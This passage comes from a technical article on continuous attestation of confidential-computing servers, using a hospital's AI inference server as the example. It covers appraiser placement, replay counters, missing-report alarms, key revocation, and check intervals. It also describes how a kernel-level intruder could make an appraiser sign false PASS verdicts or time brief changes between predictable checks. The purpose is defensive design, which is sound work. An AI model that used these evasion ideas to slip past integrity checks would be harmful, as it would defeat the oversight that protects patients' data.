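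An overall PASS covers only the layers that the operator has left active, so a server that checks only its platform layer can pass with a corrupted kernel. The framework requires the publisher to disclose which layers are active, and the hospital should read that list before relying on the verdict. Even with all three layers active, a verdict from one minute ago may include platform and image evidence from the last restart.

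The vendor's reference values override the customer's for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software. So a dishonest administrator at the company that runs the service can't approve a tampered kernel by adding its hash to the list of reference values.

Under the framework, each piece of evidence also identifies who vouched for it. A cloud company may check the processor's report itself and give the customer a signed statement that the report was valid. A customer who doesn't want to rely on the cloud company can choose to accept only evidence that traces directly to the chip maker's certificates. One server may provide both kinds, such as direct evidence for its processor and a statement from NVIDIA's online service for its GPU.

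### If the appraiser is compromised

Keylime puts its verifier on a separate machine, but MITRE's framework puts the appraiser inside the TEE or right beside it. The appraiser can be a container in the same virtual machine or a service at a more privileged level, such as AMD's level 0. This placement improves privacy and saves bandwidth, and Spina and colleagues argue that it also protects the appraisal from tampering.

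The argument about bandwidth is convincing. If each check produced 1 GB of evidence, 1,000 servers checking once a minute would send 1.44 petabytes a day.

The argument about tampering depends on who the attacker is. A TEE keeps out the host, but the intruder from the 30-day example is already inside the virtual machine and controls its kernel. If the appraiser is a container on that kernel, the intruder can alter its memory and make it sign a PASS every minute, so the reports would arrive on time with valid signatures.

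Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes. They suggest hashing its policy settings and including the hash in the image layer. But the appraiser itself judges the image layer, so this helps only if somebody outside checks the hash too. The hash also wouldn't reveal that an intruder had altered the appraiser in memory. MITRE's threat model covers a lying publisher and a cloud company's coerced verification service, but its table of threats has no entry for a compromised appraiser inside the TEE.

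In their formal analysis, Thomas and colleagues make the harsher assumption that a compromised measuring program can always fabricate evidence that passes, and that an intact one can be made to do so if it depends on a compromised kernel. Three of them also worked on MITRE's framework, yet their message filter sends its evidence to an appraiser on another machine.

| Appraiser's location | What an intruder who controls the kernel can do | Main cost |
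| --- | --- | --- |
| Container in the same virtual machine | Make it sign false verdicts | Weak protection from intruders |
| More privileged level of the same virtual machine | Send it false evidence, if the kernel helps collect the evidence | A flaw in the appraiser exposes the whole virtual machine |
| Another machine | Send it false evidence, if the kernel helps collect the evidence | Less privacy and more network traffic |

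The hospital should prefer the privileged level, with a gatherer that reads the kernel's memory directly. It should also do its own check of the processor's report to confirm which appraiser started. An operator can test for a crude fake by loading a harmless but unapproved kernel module shortly before a planned restart. If no FAIL arrives, something is wrong with the gatherer, the appraiser or the publisher. A more careful intruder could let the expected FAIL through and hide only their own changes.

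### Replay counters, missing reports and public logs

The publisher sends each verdict as a signed event containing the server's identifier, the verdict, a timestamp and a counter. The counter goes up with every event, and the validator rejects any event whose counter isn't higher than the last one it accepted. At one event a minute, the server reaches event 4,320 at the end of day 3. Once the validator accepts that event, an attacker can't replay a PASS saved from event 4,319.

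A restart resets the counter, so the validator must stop trusting the server and require a complete new attestation. It must also check timestamps, because the publisher's signed fields don't identify the current session. If the publisher runs elsewhere and keeps its key while the server restarts, event 4,319 from the old session would have a higher number than event 3 from the new one.

The validator also needs to check the appraiser's signature on the verdict, because the publisher signs the event and could otherwise change FAIL to PASS before signing it.

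#### The missing-report alarm

Counters don't help if a compromised publisher sends nothing. The framework therefore includes a missing-report alarm, which it calls a dead man's switch, and recommends setting it to twice the check interval. If the server reports nothing for 120 seconds, the publisher announces a FAIL. A silent publisher can't announce a FAIL, so the validator keeps a second timer and stops trusting the server if the publisher's messages stop.

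Silence alone doesn't show whether the host stopped the virtual machine, a cable came loose, or an intruder blocked a FAIL. Treating every silence as a compromise protects the records, but it lets anyone who can block the network for two minutes shut down the service. A failure in a shared verification service could also take 1,000 healthy servers offline at once. For that case, MITRE suggests falling back to checking evidence directly against the chip maker's certificates.

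The recommended window is tight because, if the report due at 60 seconds is lost, the next one is due at 120 seconds, just as the alarm goes off. One lost report followed by a slightly late one would therefore cut off a healthy server. Allowing a few more seconds would prevent many false alarms but lengthen an intruder's access by the same amount.

#### What a public log can prove

Spina and colleagues also want every verdict recorded in a public, append-only log, such as Sigstore's Rekor. If the publisher reports PASS to the hospital but the log has FAIL for the same event, anyone can prove that the publisher lied.

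This works only if the appraiser's signed verdict reaches the log without passing through the publisher. Otherwise, a dishonest publisher could leave the verdict out of both the log and its own output. Somebody also has to compare the two. The log doesn't protect against a compromised appraiser, whose false PASS would appear in both places. Other attackers could also use a fully public log to learn which machines have just failed, so an operator might prefer to log only hashes of the verdicts and reveal the contents to auditors.

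### Releasing keys and taking them back

The hospital can make access depend on these verdicts by keeping its decryption keys in a separate key service, which releases a key only to a server that currently passes. After a FAIL, the server gets no more keys.

The key service must identify the program requesting a key, as well as the machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers. An attestation of the whole machine covers what was present at launch, but containers start later, so two different containers on one machine present the same report. If the key service relied on that report alone, any container could fetch another's keys. Confidential AI's system therefore also ties each key to an exact container image and its startup options. This also helps with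 the use gap, because a server restarted with an extra logging option would not get the key.

After a service revokes a workload's keys, it can refuse later requests for them, but it can't erase copies an intruder already has. Spina and colleagues write that the workload "effectively becomes inert" at that point, which is too optimistic if the server already has a copy. In Confidential AI's own example, the decrypted model weights stay in the server's memory, where an intruder who controls the kernel can read them.

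Revocation therefore protects more when each key decrypts less. Suppose the hospital's archive has 500,000 records and one key decrypts them all. An intruder who obtains that key and can copy the encrypted files can read every record, even if the key is revoked a minute later. If each record has its own key instead, and the service releases at most two keys per second, an intruder with 240 seconds of access can decrypt at most 480 records.

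Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) describes key release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A lease works well for access to another service, which can refuse an expired credential, but poorly for a key that decrypts data an intruder already holds.

After a FAIL, Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the whole virtual machine instead of repairing it. A repaired machine might pass its next check while still containing something the checks don't cover. The replacement has to pass a complete attestation and can't inherit the old machine's permissions. But if the intruder came in through a flaw in the approved image, the replacement has the same flaw, so someone has to find out what happened before putting the replacement into service.

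### How long access can outlast a change

The inference server may also need credentials for other services, such as the hospital's archive. The framework describes using SPIFFE, a standard for program identities, and SPIRE, software that issues them. SPIRE renews the server's credential as long as the server passes its checks, and stops renewing it after a FAIL. The recommended maximum lifetime for a credential is two to three times the check interval, so up to 180 seconds with checks every 60 seconds.

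Some systems can revoke a credential at once, and others have to wait for it to expire. In the worst case, waiting goes like this:

1. At 0 seconds, the server passes a check. An intruder alters the kernel immediately afterwards.
2. Just before 60 seconds, the server renews its credential for another 180 seconds.
3. At 60 seconds, the next check fails and renewals stop.
4. At about 240 seconds, the credential expires.

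If the intruder also blocks all reports, the alarm goes off at 120 seconds. The server can renew its credential just before that, so its access ends at about 300 seconds.

For a check interval $I$ and a credential lifetime of $3I$, the longest delay in withdrawing access is therefore $4I$ for a failed check and $5I$ for silence. Immediate revocation reduces these delays to $I$ and $2I$.

| Check interval | Failed check, immediate revocation | Silence, immediate revocation | Failed check, expiry only | Silence, expiry only |
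| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 240 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 72 minutes | 72 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 6 hours |

The last row applies MITRE's ratios to the interval in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*. A machine in that system has to keep passing checks to stay eligible for new work, but a later failure can't erase the disk key it received at boot.

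These delays don't include the time the check takes, which averaged 5.48 seconds in the tests by Thomas and colleagues. They also apply only to changes that the check can detect, and the delay has no limit for a change that no check covers.

Reducing the credential lifetime from 180 to 120 seconds is an easy improvement. It takes a minute off both expiry delays without adding kernel checks, though the server has to renew its credentials more often. Immediate revocation saves three minutes, but only if every service that accepts the credential receives the revocation promptly. The hospital can act fastest on the records it hasn't sent yet, because it can stop sending them.

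### Changes that last 15 seconds

An intruder may alter the kernel, copy what they want and restore it before the next check. Suppose the operator runs one check at a random moment in each window of length $T$, and the intruder's change lasts for a shorter time $d$. If the check is instantaneous and the change falls within one window, the chance of catching it is

$$P = \frac{d}{T}$$

With 60-second windows, a 15-second change has a 15/60 = 25% chance of being detected, or as little as about 23% if it runs from one window into the next. With 72-minute windows, the chance is 15/4,320, or about 0.35%. The decentralised system would do even worse, because its repeated attestations never detect a change made only in the kernel's memory.

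Random checks are more likely to catch an intruder who has to return. If the intruder makes ten separate 15-second changes, the chance of detecting at least one is $1 - 0.75^{10}$ = 94% with 60-second windows, but only 3.4% with 72-minute windows.

Predictable checks lose this advantage. If a check runs at the start of every minute, the intruder can wait for it to finish, make the change, and restore the kernel 15 seconds later. The chance of detection is zero, however often the intruder repeats this. The timing is fairly easy to learn, because the framework requires publishers to disclose the interval, and an intruder who controls the kernel can usually tell when a checking program runs.

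Fixed checks catch any detectable change that lasts longer than the interval, whereas two random checks in neighbouring windows can be almost 120 seconds apart. That gap would lengthen the delays above and leave the missing-report alarm no room for a lost report, so it makes sense to keep the fixed schedule and add random checks. The framework already recommends letting a validator request an extra check at any time, mainly for investigations and audits. The hospital's validator could use the same feature once a minute at random moments.

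Random timing doesn't help against an intruder who can undo the change after a check begins. Thomas and colleagues assume that an attacker may be able to do this, and their kernel check takes about five seconds, which leaves some time to react. Random checks are also likely to miss very short changes. Copying an encryption key might take one second, and one random check each minute would have only a 1.7% chance of catching it. A valuable signing key should therefore stay in a TPM or at a privileged level, where the kernel can't read it.

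### What frequent checks cost

On a single server, checking more often is fairly cheap. Thomas and colleagues tested their message filter at three intervals and also timed how long the same machine took to compile the Linux kernel:

| Check interval | Fewer messages handled | Longer compilation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 30 seconds | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 15 seconds | 1.3% | 2.3% |

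The interval can't shrink much further with this software, because each attestation already takes more than a third of a 15-second interval. An inference server may also slow down more or less than a mail filter.

In a large fleet, the problem is the volume of checks. Checking 1,000 servers once a minute produces 1.44 million appraisals a day. Checking eight GPUs in each server at the same rate adds 11.5 million GPU reports a day. Spreading the server checks evenly across each minute results in about 17 appraisals a second instead of a burst of 1,000.

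At this scale, if one appraisal in 100,000 wrongly fails, about 14 healthy servers lose access every day, and the framework's recommended response is to replace each of them. Staff who see 14 false alarms a day will probably start to dismiss them. Spina and colleagues therefore advise large operators to automate recovery but involve people according to how serious the failure is.

The decentralised system has a harsh automatic rule that ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first attested. If that address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the machine's owner has to request a new one. This makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk to another site, but it also locks out legitimate users when an internet provider makes a routine address change.

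### Choosing a depth and an interval

An operator can work through the choices in this order:

1. **Choose the depth.** Platform checks alone are enough if the customer only needs to know that the TEE is genuine. Image checks are necessary if it matters which software started. Runtime checks are necessary if the server runs for a long time and handles input from strangers, as the hospital's does.
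2. **Decide how much exposure is tolerable.** If the hospital sends two records per second and could accept losing 100, the limit is 50 seconds.
3. **Calculate the interval.** With immediate revocation, divide the limit by two to allow for silence, which gives 25 seconds. If credentials can only expire and last three intervals, divide it by five, which gives 10 seconds.
4. **Compare it with the time a check takes.** A 10-second interval leaves little room for a 5.48-second attestation, so the hospital would do better to arrange immediate revocation and check every 20 seconds. That leaves about 10 seconds for the check and for slow reports.
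5. **Add random checks** if a short change could do serious harm, and keep the most valuable keys out of the kernel's reach.
6. **Decide what ALERT and silence will do.** Test this by disconnecting a server and seeing which services still accept it, and for how long.
7. **Estimate the false alarms across the whole fleet.** If there are too many, improve the reference values before lengthening the interval.

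The 100-record limit covers only detectable changes that last until the next check. An intruder who gains access repeatedly for short periods could take more than 100 records in total.

#### Industrial control systems

This procedure must change for machines that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. These machines often read their sensors and adjust the equipment in a fixed cycle, and a late adjustment can be dangerous. Spina and colleagues say that checks must not delay this cycle, so the operator should run them outside the time reserved for control or slow them down.

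Suppose a controller runs on a 100-millisecond cycle and needs 80 milliseconds of each cycle. A kernel check that needs 5.05 seconds of processor time and can use only the remaining 20 milliseconds takes about 253 cycles, or 25 seconds. It can therefore run every 60 seconds, but not every 15. The slower check also gives an intruder more time to alter parts of the kernel that the check has already examined.

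The framework advises operators to fit the check interval to the control cycle and says that checking more than once per cycle adds no security. With a 100-millisecond cycle, that lower limit hardly matters, since a kernel check takes far longer than one cycle. The damage the equipment could do between checks matters more. If a tank can overflow in 30 seconds, a check every 60 seconds can't prevent it, and the tank needs a separate device that closes the valve at a safe level.

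Withdrawing a controller's access can be dangerous, because a controller that loses its keys might stop a cooling pump at the wrong moment. Microsoft recommends independent approval, an interlock (a device that physically prevents an unsafe action) or fail-safe behaviour for AI actions with serious or irreversible consequences. For similar reasons, a failed check should probably first cut the controller's connection to the office network and block new remote commands. Local control could continue until an engineer brings the equipment to a safe state.

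Some industrial sites also lose their outside connection for hours. Microsoft warns that they can't depend on a cloud service to revoke access during that time, so they need to verify and enforce the rules locally. A second machine on site could do this using a stored copy of the reference values. If it can't get acceptable evidence, it should postpone risky operations and leave routine ones running.

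Faster checks also won't catch a harmful command that looks normal. According to MITRE's threat model, the framework's runtime monitoring doesn't inspect the values inside industrial commands. A compromised gateway that is authorized to set a pump's pressure could set it too high over a permitted connection, so the pump itself should enforce a maximum.
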